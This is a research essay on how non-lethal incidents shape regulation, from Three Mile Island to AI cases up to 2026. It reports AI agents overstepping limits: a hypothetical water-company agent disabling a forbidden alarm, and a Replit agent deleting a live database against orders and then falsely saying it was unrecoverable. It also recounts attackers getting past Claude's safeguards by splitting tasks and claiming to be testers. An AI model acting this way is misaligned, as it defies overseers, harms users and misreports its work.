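Organised groups try to start cascades. Kuran and Sunstein call these groups availability entrepreneurs, and their examples include environmental organisations that publicise Three Mile Island and corporations that publicise huge damages awards to win support for limiting lawsuits. Such campaigns can draw attention to neglected problems, but they can also spread errors. Opponents can fill the agenda with lesser issues, persuade people that the matter is not the government's business, or call the event unforeseeable.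 DeLeo and colleagues point out that calling it unforeseeable shifts the blame from human failure to chance.

However, a growing volume of alarmed posts is weak evidence of a cascade. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.8 million tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's launch. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined late, rather than because early users changed their minds. Another reason for caution is that people who repeat a warning may want limits on AI because of the kind of society they favour, rather than because they have copied other people's estimate of the danger. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006), a critique of Sunstein's approach to risk, argued that risk regulation also endorses some contested cultural values over others.

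### What decides the outcome

Having a proposal drafted before the incident is probably the most important advantage, since writing one from scratch can take longer than public attention lasts. It helps if the draft has already survived objections from lawyers, budget officials and the companies it would bind.

The next best thing is an agency that can act without a new law. DeLeo and colleagues note that the attention a problem gets depends partly on the rules already in force and on whether it falls within one policy area or several. The same AI model may be used to write software, advise patients and screen job applicants, so an incident may concern several regulators without clearly being any one regulator's responsibility.

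Organised advocates keep pressing an issue after reporters move on. They know which committee to approach and can supply witnesses at short notice. They also do better when the event discredits their main opponent, for example when the company whose model caused the incident had assured legislators that no such incident could happen. That advantage may not last, because a company that fails to prevent regulation can still propose its own draft rules. Signé describes research by Khanal and colleagues on how large technology companies highlight some problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research.

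All of this has to happen before attention fades. DeLeo and colleagues put the limit at roughly the period when the public and the media are focused on the disaster and the recovery. A non-lethal incident may leave little to recover from, which probably shortens that period.

### The fast path and the slow path

An agency using its existing powers can sometimes act within weeks, but passing a statute often takes a year or more. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, became law the year after the Exxon Valdez spill.

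A water company uses an AI agent to schedule its pumps. A low-pressure alarm keeps interrupting the agent, and one night the agent changes the alarm's settings, which its instructions forbid. Pressure falls for nine hours in a town of 60,000 people, and the company tells residents to boil their water. Nobody falls ill, but the story leads the national news. The water regulator responds at once, and a legislator revives a two-year-old bill that would require independent tests of AI agents in essential services.

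| Path and time | What happens | How it can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, week 1 | The regulator asks every water company whether its agents can alter alarms | The regulator has no engineers who can assess the answers |
| Fast, week 3 | It orders companies to put alarms beyond the agents' reach | Its powers do not cover the agent's supplier, or a court suspends the order |
| Fast, month 4 | It replaces the emergency order with a permanent rule | The order expires after coverage has ended, and nobody renews it |
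| Slow, month 2 | A committee holds a hearing | Another crisis takes over the committee's schedule |
| Slow, month 5 | The committee approves the bill | Members disagree about which services are essential |
| Slow, month 9 | The first chamber passes it | Party leaders give the time to another bill |
| Slow, month 13 | The second chamber passes it | Industry groups win amendments that the first chamber rejects |
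| Slow, month 16 | The president signs it | The president vetoes it |

Suppose the bill has a 70% chance of getting through each of the five slow stages once it has reached that stage. Its chance of becoming law is

$$0.7^5\approx 0.17$$

If public anger makes the hearing certain but changes nothing else, the bill's overall chance rises only to 24%. The bill would need about an 87% chance at every stage to have an even chance overall. Public alarm is strongest in the first weeks, but most of the obstacles come later.

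Some American evidence suggests that public concern is more closely linked to what Congress discusses than to what it enacts. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson compared what the public named as the country's most important problem with what the federal government did over roughly half a century. Averaged across policy areas, the correlation with public concern was 0.32 for congressional hearings and 0.30 for bills introduced, but only 0.13 for statutes. A hearing after an AI incident is therefore a poor sign that a law will follow.

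In the same study, the correlation for presidents' executive orders was 0.14, about as low as for statutes. This may not hold for agencies, which mostly act through inspections, warning letters and their own rules. But it suggests that the power to act quickly is not enough unless someone in office also wants to use it.

The fast path also reaches fewer companies. The water regulator's order would not cover the same agent in a power station. It might also weaken the case for the bill, because opponents could say the regulator had already dealt with the problem.

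### Would the change have come anyway?

An event may get the credit for a change that was already on its way. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand on which grains fall one at a time until there is a landslide, whose size may have little to do with the last grain. Nuclear power is one example. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in their 1991 book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity "too cheap to meter" and two decades later were just as convinced that it was dangerous. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so it cannot have caused that reversal, though it may have determined what governments did about it.

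The difference between speeding up a law and causing it is partly one of degree. If a stalled bill has a constant chance $p$ of passing each year, the average wait is $1/p$ years. An event that gets the bill passed at once therefore brings the law forward by about two years if the annual chance was 50%, and by about 25 years if it was 4%. In the second case the event comes close to causing the law, because AI changes so quickly that a law passed 25 years later would hardly be the same one.

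The best evidence would come from comparing places with similar politics, only some of which paid much attention to the event. If the places that paid little attention adopt the same rule within a few years, the event mostly brought it forward. If they don't, the event probably caused the rule. But news of a major AI incident reaches almost every country within hours, so a clean comparison group may not exist.

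Researchers can also look at a bill's progress before the incident. A bill that was gaining sponsors every month probably needed the incident less than one that had not moved for years. If the final law contains a requirement that addresses the incident's particular failure and appears in no earlier draft, the incident probably changed the law's content as well as its date. Any such study should include comparable incidents that led to no law, because a researcher who starts from new laws and looks back for a trigger will nearly always find one.

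## Non-lethal events that changed policy on other technologies, and some that did not

Three Mile Island is probably the most famous accident that killed nobody. It changed how the United States regulates reactors. The BBC's *Fragile future for US nuclear power* gives the usual account, that the accident made such an impression on Americans that it also helped limit nuclear power across the country. But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before it happened, so it is a good case for separating what an event caused from what was already under way.

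### A valve that stuck open

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, while instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed.

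No instrument showed how much water covered the fuel, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. The operators judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. That level was high, so they cut back the flow of emergency cooling water. But water was pouring out through the valve, and the fuel was overheating.

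About half of the reactor's core melted, but very little dangerous radiation got out. The roughly two million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, about what people in the area receive from natural sources in a year.

Whether the accident was non-lethal depends on cancers that appeared later. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), an NRC-sponsored history, reviews the studies. Researchers at Columbia University found no convincing evidence that the radiation had affected cancer rates. In 1997 a University of North Carolina team reanalysed the same data and concluded that the radiation had increased leukaemia and lung cancer, but the Columbia team disputed this conclusion. A University of Pittsburgh group then followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles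 of the plant, and by 1998 found almost no difference between observed and expected cancer deaths. "Non-lethal" therefore seems a fair description, although no study of this size could rule out a handful of deaths.

In 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar chain of events began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but an operator stopped the leak by closing another valve. Neither the NRC nor Babcock and Wilcox, the company that designed both reactors, gave other plants an effective warning. Both also had drafts of a report by the engineer Carlyle Michelson on how the pressurizer could mislead operators, but neither pursued it. The near miss changed almost nothing, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island led to a presidential inquiry.

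### The 1,200-millirem reading

Much of the alarm came from a misunderstanding on the third day. On the morning of Friday 30 March, operators released radioactive gas to relieve the pressure in a tank. A helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the plant's exhaust stack, but the reading at the edge of the site was 14.

Meanwhile, NRC staff at headquarters had heard, wrongly, that the plant was about to release gas continuously. One of them, Lake Barrett, quickly estimated the radiation this would produce on the ground at the site's north gate and also got 1,200 millirems an hour. At almost the same moment, a colleague phoned from the state capital to ask about a 1,200-millirem reading. Senior staff assumed the reading had been taken outside the plant and, without checking with the site, advised Pennsylvania to evacuate the area. After a few hours of argument, Governor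 Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children to leave.

The officials who wanted an evacuation were wrong about the number but closer to the truth about the reactor than those who urged calm. Nobody knew then that the core had melted, and strong evidence came only in 1985. Walker believes that if the experts had known, they would have recommended a full evacuation and Thornburgh would have ordered one.

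Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, thought the sight of experts who didn't know what to do shook the public most. That fits Slovic's account of a signal event. The accident's timing also added to the shock. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had happened to open in cinemas 12 days earlier, and one of its characters warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable.

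### The inquiry and the new rules

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that autumn. Its members blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a regulator that sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Carter's staff and the agencies concerned fully endorsed 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations. A proposal to halt new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commission.

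The NRC made most of the changes under its existing powers. It installed direct telephone lines to every plant, set up an office to study data from working reactors and expanded a programme, begun in 1977, that stationed inspectors at plants. It also stopped issuing licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. That pause ended in February 1980, according to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022), a statistical study of American reactor licensing.

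The rule on emergency planning took longer, even though the idea already existed. In August 1980 the NRC announced that it would approve no new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. Congress's auditors had urged something very similar 17 months earlier, in a report that happened to come out on 30 March 1979, the day of the 1,200-millirem confusion.

Congress was more reluctant. In July 1979 the Senate narrowly voted three times against letting the NRC supply emergency plans for states that refused to cooperate. The Kemeny Commission's most controversial idea, to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, also failed. Carter's advisers opposed it and pointed out that no key members of Congress supported it.

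Nuclear executives realised that a bad accident at one plant could ruin all of them, so in January 1980 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations on their own initiative. It inspects and rates plants and puts pressure on the managers of the worst ones. The executives also hoped it would leave the NRC with less to do.

### Did the accident end reactor building?

American utilities were ordering fewer reactors well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They ordered a record 44 in 1973, but only 11 in total between 1975 and 1978. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, report that every reactor ordered after 1973 was eventually abandoned, and that utilities had made about 40% of all their cancellations before 1979. The accident cannot have caused those earlier cancellations. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*,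 repeat the 40% figure and warn against attributing every change in support for nuclear power to prominent accidents.

The main reason for the slump was that utilities had expected people to use far more electricity than they did. Until the early 1970s demand grew by about 7% a year, and from the late 1970s by about 3%. Over the ten years or so that a reactor might take to plan and build, the difference is very large:

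$$1.07^{10}\approx 1.97,\qquad 1.03^{10}\approx 1.34$$

A utility that had planned for demand to nearly double would have needed only about a third of the capacity it planned to add. American utilities usually aimed to have 15–20% more capacity than peak demand required. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the figure stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which hurt anyone borrowing to build a large power station.

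Regulation was also tightening before the accident. Benson places the turning point at about 1970. In 1971 a federal court ordered the government to properly assess each plant's environmental effects. Construction permit reviews had taken 14 months on average before the ruling, but those in progress at the time took 40 months.

Other writers put much more weight on the accident. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of reactors that were under construction in 1979 and entered service later. Their median cost was 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. The costs exclude interest, so Pielke attributes the increase to physical rework, much of it on parts that builders had to redesign to meet new rules. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, the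 think tank behind the study, concludes that the United States stopped building nuclear plants as a result.

The comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect. Costs and building times were already rising, so reactors begun later would have been more expensive anyway. Utilities with too much capacity also had good reason to build slowly. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, alleged that the study's data were cherry-picked. Still, an increase of this size is hard to attribute entirely to slow demand, and even Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules delayed some unfinished plants and made them more expensive.

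Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They start from a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000. But by 1978 the Department of Energy had already cut the forecast for that year to 500 at most, and perhaps only 200, which means that much of the expected growth had disappeared before the accident.

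On this evidence, the accident changed safety rules quickly, made half-built reactors more expensive and gave utilities another reason not to order new ones, but it did not cause the collapse in orders. The glut of power stations would have discouraged orders for years anyway, so nobody can say how soon they would have recovered without the accident.

### Four more events that changed policy

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody. The Soviet government had announced a successful test of a long-range missile that August, but the satellite passing overhead made a far greater impression on Americans. In July 1958 President Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, and in September he signed another that put federal money into science, mathematics and language teaching. Supporters of federal aid to education had been trying for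 years to pass such a law. Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, suggested calling it a defence bill, and it became the National Defense Education Act. The United States responded to Sputnik by speeding up, so an alarming AI incident might not lead to the caution that some people hope for.

The Morris worm was a self-copying program that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released on 2 November 1988. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself so often that computers became unusable. It reached 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, according to a rough estimate at the time. It destroyed no files and killed nobody. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies, and other countries later set up similar teams. Congress passed no new law because of the worm.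 Prosecutors charged Morris under a 1986 statute, and he received probation and a fine.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. No deaths are known, though the edits may affect the girls' health in ways nobody can yet foresee. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade such work but carried no criminal penalties. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A year later, China made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo.

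Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 criminals locked some of its office computers and demanded a ransom, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol and many stations ran dry, but there were no known deaths. Until then the Transportation Security Administration had only given pipeline companies voluntary advice on computer security. Twenty days after the attack, the agency ordered them to report such incidents within 12 hours. In March 2022 Congress passed a wider law on reporting attacks, but the law depended on detailed rules that officials did not propose until 2024.

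### Three that changed much less

In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax announced that intruders had stolen personal data, including social security numbers, on what turned out to be about 147 million people. The company had failed to fix a known flaw in its software. The theft exposed nearly half the country to fraud. Congress held angry hearings, and eight months later it let people freeze their credit records for free, as a small part of a law that mainly loosened banking rules. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. Congress still did not pass a national law on data breaches, which its members had been proposing for more than a decade. Less than seven weeks after the announcement, the Senate even voted to cancel a new rule that would have made it easier for customers to sue financial companies as a group.

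On 3 February 2023 a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later, officials feared an explosion and had crews burn the vinyl chloride in five tank cars, which sent a huge black cloud over the town. Investigators recorded no deaths or injuries, although residents complained of rashes and headaches, and the long-term effects are unknown. Within a month, senators from both parties had introduced a rail safety bill. A committee approved it in May, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025. In 2024 the railway regulator required most trains to have a crew of at least two, but it had proposed that rule before the derailment.

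On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Nobody has confirmed a death, though it would be hard to prove that no patient died because of a delay. A House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive two months later, and Congress took no further action. CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages, and Microsoft started redesigning Windows so that a faulty security program would be less likely to crash the computer. These changes may well prevent a similar failure, but no law requires either company to keep them.

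### What the events have in common

| Event | New kind of event? | Easy to see? | Clear culprit? | Proposal ready? | Body with power to act? | Main response and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Licensing pause at once; emergency-planning rule, 17 months |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Space and education laws, 10–11 months |
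| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Emergency response team, weeks |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Prison sentence, 13 months; criminal law, 25 months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Binding orders, 20 days |
| Equifax, 2017 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Free credit freezes, 8 months |
| East Palestine, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No new rail safety law |
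| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | One hearing, 2 months; no new rules |

Visibility doesn't distinguish the events that changed policy from those that did not. The cloud over East Palestine and the airport queues during the CrowdStrike outage were as easy to film as anything at Three Mile Island. A clear culprit doesn't seem to help either, since Equifax, Norfolk Southern (the railway at East Palestine) and CrowdStrike were all easy to blame. Having a clear culprit may even hinder new rules, because a lawsuit or resignation can satisfy people who think only one company failed.

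Novelty better explains which events changed policy. Americans had never seen a satellite or a serious accident at a commercial reactor. But they had read about many stolen databases, and more than a thousand trains derail in the United States in a typical year. This agrees with Slovic's finding that unfamiliar hazards have more signal value.

Having an agency that can act without waiting for a legislature also seems to matter, perhaps more than having a finished proposal. Colonial Pipeline and Equifax were both victims of familiar crimes, and reformers had ideas ready in both cases. But the Transportation Security Administration could issue binding orders to pipeline companies at once, while the Federal Trade Commission, which pursued Equifax, had no general power to fine a company for a first offence. East Palestine fits this pattern less well, because the railway regulator can issue emergency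 orders but relied mainly on non-binding safety advisories. It had used emergency orders in 2013, after an oil train killed 47 people in Quebec.

The table leaves out national security, which may explain as much as any of the features it lists. Officials treated Sputnik, the Morris worm and Colonial Pipeline partly as national security matters, which made money and emergency powers easier to obtain. American prosecutors accused Chinese military officers of the Equifax theft only in 2020, long after public attention had moved on.

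Eight cases are far too few to settle this. If coin tosses assigned "yes" or "no" to each event, the answers would match the outcome, or its exact opposite, in at least seven of the eight cases about 7% of the time. A researcher who tests ten such meaningless features therefore has roughly an even chance of finding one that seems to predict the outcome. The entries are also judgements made in hindsight. If only binding new rules counted as a response, the Morris worm would join the weaker group and novelty would look less important.

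A more serious problem is that these events are famous, and an event is more likely to become famous if it leads to new laws. AI Impacts chose the events in its catalogue because activists had used them to press for new policies. It describes only two of the 12, extreme weather and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, as having little or no clear effect on policy. The catalogue omits Davis-Besse, as one would expect for a near miss that outsiders hardly noticed.

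Suppose an industry has 1,000 non-lethal accidents, and 20 of them lead to new rules. People remember 16 of those 20, but only four of the other 980. A researcher who studies the 20 remembered accidents will find that 80% changed the rules, although only 2% of all the accidents did. The researcher can avoid this bias by starting from a list compiled before the consequences were known, such as a regulator's incident log, and following every entry. Adding Equifax, East Palestine and CrowdStrike to the comparison helps only a little, because they are famous too.

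## AI incidents before July 2026, and why reactions differed

The AI Incident Database lists AI incidents whether or not any government reacted, and its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. In one entry from that month, a transcription tool added illegal drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. If 50 of the 1,697 had each led to a binding order against an AI company, which is probably too high, the rate would be about 3%.

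The seven AI incidents compared here are much better known than most entries in the database. They can help explain why reactions differ, but they can't show how often incidents provoke a reaction. Four brought official action within weeks, while the other three led to apologies, account bans or a hearing.

### Four fast responses

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. The Garante's president issued the order alone, under an urgent procedure, and the other members ratified it nine days later. The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy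 law, which lets national authorities restrict a company's use of personal data.

The leak drew the Garante's attention, but most of its complaints were about other problems. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI, lists the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, false statements about real people, and the absence of age checks. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) reported that the missing age checks were pivotal. These problems had all existed since ChatGPT's launch four months before the leak, so the leak explains the timing of the Garante's action better than the reasons for it.

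The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and OpenAI had to meet seven of them by the end of April before the service could return. OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and began asking users their age. It restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. The court held that the case should have gone to the Irish regulator because OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland by the time the Garante decided it. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), a commentary written the day after the ruling, notes that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It argues that the Garante's earlier temporary block of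 ChatGPT achieved a good deal, because it changed a product with hundreds of millions of users within weeks.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

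Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown to officials ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and obtained the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. The order cited the car's behaviour and the company's misrepresentation.

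The DMV knew from the first meeting that the car had run over a pedestrian, and it let the service continue. It later learned of the dragging and of Cruise's failure to disclose it at about the same time, so it is unclear from the timing which contributed more to Cruise losing its permits. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement, running until November 2027, under which prosecutors can revive the charge. GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) attributed the decision to the cost of expansion and growing competition and did not mention the crash, though a company in its position would have had reasons to leave it out.

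On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on junk calls. The ruling, which took effect immediately (FCC, 2024), means that such calls generally need the recipient's consent.

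The FCC was already well on its way to this decision. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), the commission had opened an inquiry into the question in November 2023 and received comments from 26 state attorneys general. The call probably brought the ruling forward by months.

Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the call, said he did it to warn people about AI. He boasted that for $500 he had got about $5 million worth of media attention and regulatory action. If he was telling the truth, he set out to create a signal event and succeeded. The FCC fined him $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which was illegal regardless of the new ruling. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025. That same month the Supreme Court held that trial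 courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a judge could now disagree with the FCC about whether the law covers AI voices.

Around New Year 2026, users of the social platform X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. A poll question in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) gave the total as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children.

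Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later, though both lifted their blocks within about three weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI, the developer, to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission began proceedings under its own law on online platforms on 26 January. By then X had restricted the feature. In February Britain brought into force an offence of creating such images. Parliament had passed it the year before, so the rule predated the incident, as in the robocall case.

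### Two hacking campaigns and a deleted database

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The group had split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was testing a client's defences.

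Security specialists took this very seriously, and a committee of the US House of Representatives called Anthropic to a hearing in December, but no regulator publicly ordered Anthropic or its competitors to change anything. Anthropic argued that the abilities that had helped the attackers also made its models essential for defence, which gave worried officials a reason to buy more AI.

A few weeks later, an intruder began using AI coding agents to break into Mexican government systems. The breach eventually affected nine agencies and a large amount of citizens' personal data. Security researchers made it public in February 2026. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the public bodies named in the reports denied being breached.

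The deleted database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then produced an incorrect message that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised and separated customers' test databases from their live ones. Lemkin got his data back, and the matter ended there.

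| Incident | Direct harm | Power used | Delay | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leak, 2023 | Chat titles and some subscribers' details exposed | EU privacy law | 10 days | Service restored in 2023; fine annulled |
| Cruise, 2023 | One pedestrian badly injured | State permit rules | 22 days | No robotaxi business; prosecution agreement still running |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Thousands of voters told not to vote | 1991 junk-call law | 18 days | Consultant fined but acquitted |
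| Grok images, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people, including children | Laws on online content | Under two weeks | National blocks lifted; new British offence in force |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A few organisations breached | None against the developer | – | One congressional hearing |
| Mexican breach, 2025–26 | Personal data taken from nine agencies | None against the developer | – | Accounts banned |
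| Deleted database, 2025 | One company's data lost, then recovered | None | – | Product changed voluntarily |

The size of the harm does little to explain why reactions to these cases differed. The Mexican breach exposed far more sensitive information than the ChatGPT leak, and it was deliberate.

### Does it take a death?

None of the seven incidents killed anyone, so they cannot show how much a death would have strengthened the reaction. The closest comparison is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

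The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found serious failures at Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* explains that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to do so. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, but NTSB investigators found no sign that it had ever checked this operator's video.

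Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Korosec (2018), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*, called the move notable because the governor favoured light regulation and had welcomed self-driving cars. Uber had already stopped testing elsewhere. It closed its Arizona operation in May, cutting about 300 jobs, and announced the sale of its self-driving unit in 2020.

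The company whose car killed someone lost its right to test in one state after eight days. It took 22 days for the other company, whose car injured someone, to lose its permits in one state. Both companies halted their cars nationwide and eventually gave up the business. The death may have sped up the state's response by two weeks.

In Washington, Uber's fatal crash had less effect than Cruise's non-lethal one. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make companies submit safety reports before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) refused, on the grounds that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to transparency and safety. Cruise recalled 950 cars and paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty on top of the criminal fine. The law explains this difference better than outrage does. Both federal penalties were for incomplete crash reports, and NHTSA did not require companies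 to report such crashes until 2021, so Uber had no such report to falsify in 2018.

The two cases also differ in whom people could blame. Cruise's car had nobody in it, while Uber's had a human in the driver's seat, whom the NTSB named as the probable cause and Arizona prosecuted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation. Herzberg may also have had fewer people to campaign for her because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, had drugs in her blood and had no home address.

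Two crashes five years apart are limited evidence. They show that an incident can provoke a strong reaction without killing anyone, and that a fatal one may not lead to a new federal rule. They don't show that deaths make no difference, because nobody knows whether Arizona's governor would have acted if the crash there had only caused an injury.

### Victims, culprits, powers and pictures

The most obvious difference is that the first group of incidents was far easier to illustrate on television than the second. Viewers could hear the fake Biden or imagine lying under a car. The espionage campaign consisted of commands run on distant servers, targeting organisations that Anthropic did not name. This matches Khan's contrast between deepfakes and the SolarWinds attack.

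Reactions also depend on who is harmed. Officials could easily imagine the next Grok image showing their own daughter, and the robocall interfered with voting, which every politician depends on. Slingshot Strategies found in its poll that the Grok images drew more visceral reactions than any other subject, and that these reactions crossed the usual dividing lines. Yet only 34% of respondents reacted mainly with outrage and disgust, and 13% had never heard of the affair. The question also included the number of images, which may itself have prompted some of the outrage.

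The AI cases suggest that an AI company faces action when its own product appears to have done the harmful thing. This is narrower than the idea that a clear culprit makes action more likely, which the comparison with other technologies did not seem to support. Grok's account posted the images, and no human drove the Cruise car. In the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach, criminals or spies used the model against the victims, and most people blame whoever misuses a tool before they blame its maker. The robocall also fits, since the FCC's ruling bound the people who make calls and placed no duty on whoever sold the voice-cloning software.

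A knife attack in Zürich is a stronger test of how much sympathetic victims matter. In October 2024 a student stabbed three five-year-old boys there, and the AI Incident Database lists the case because, according to the indictment, he had used ChatGPT to plan it. The victims were highly sympathetic and the crime is easy to picture, but the public had known it as a stabbing for almost two years before reports of the trial drew attention to the chatbot. People are unlikely to demand rules for AI after an incident if they don't know AI was involved.

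Existing legal power looks like the best explanation, because every fast response used a law already on the books. This is partly true by definition, since new statutes take so long to pass that selecting for speed excludes nearly all of them.

The weaker cases are more informative because they show whether officials who wanted to act could have done so. In November 2025, they mostly could not. California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for the largest models. Mexico had abolished its independent data protection authority in March 2025 and given the work to a government ministry. When someone stole data from nine government agencies, the body responsible for protecting citizens' data was part of the same government as the agencies that had failed to protect it. Replit's customer had a contract, and no regulator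 is responsible for protecting businesses from their own software.

The espionage campaign also weakens the suggestion from the older cases that treating an event as a national security matter makes money and powers easier to obtain. Anthropic blamed a foreign government, but the known response was a hearing. Officials may have responded in secret. Blaming a foreign enemy may also direct anger abroad, as happened after Sputnik, and make restrictions on domestic companies less attractive.

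### Why only Italy blocked ChatGPT

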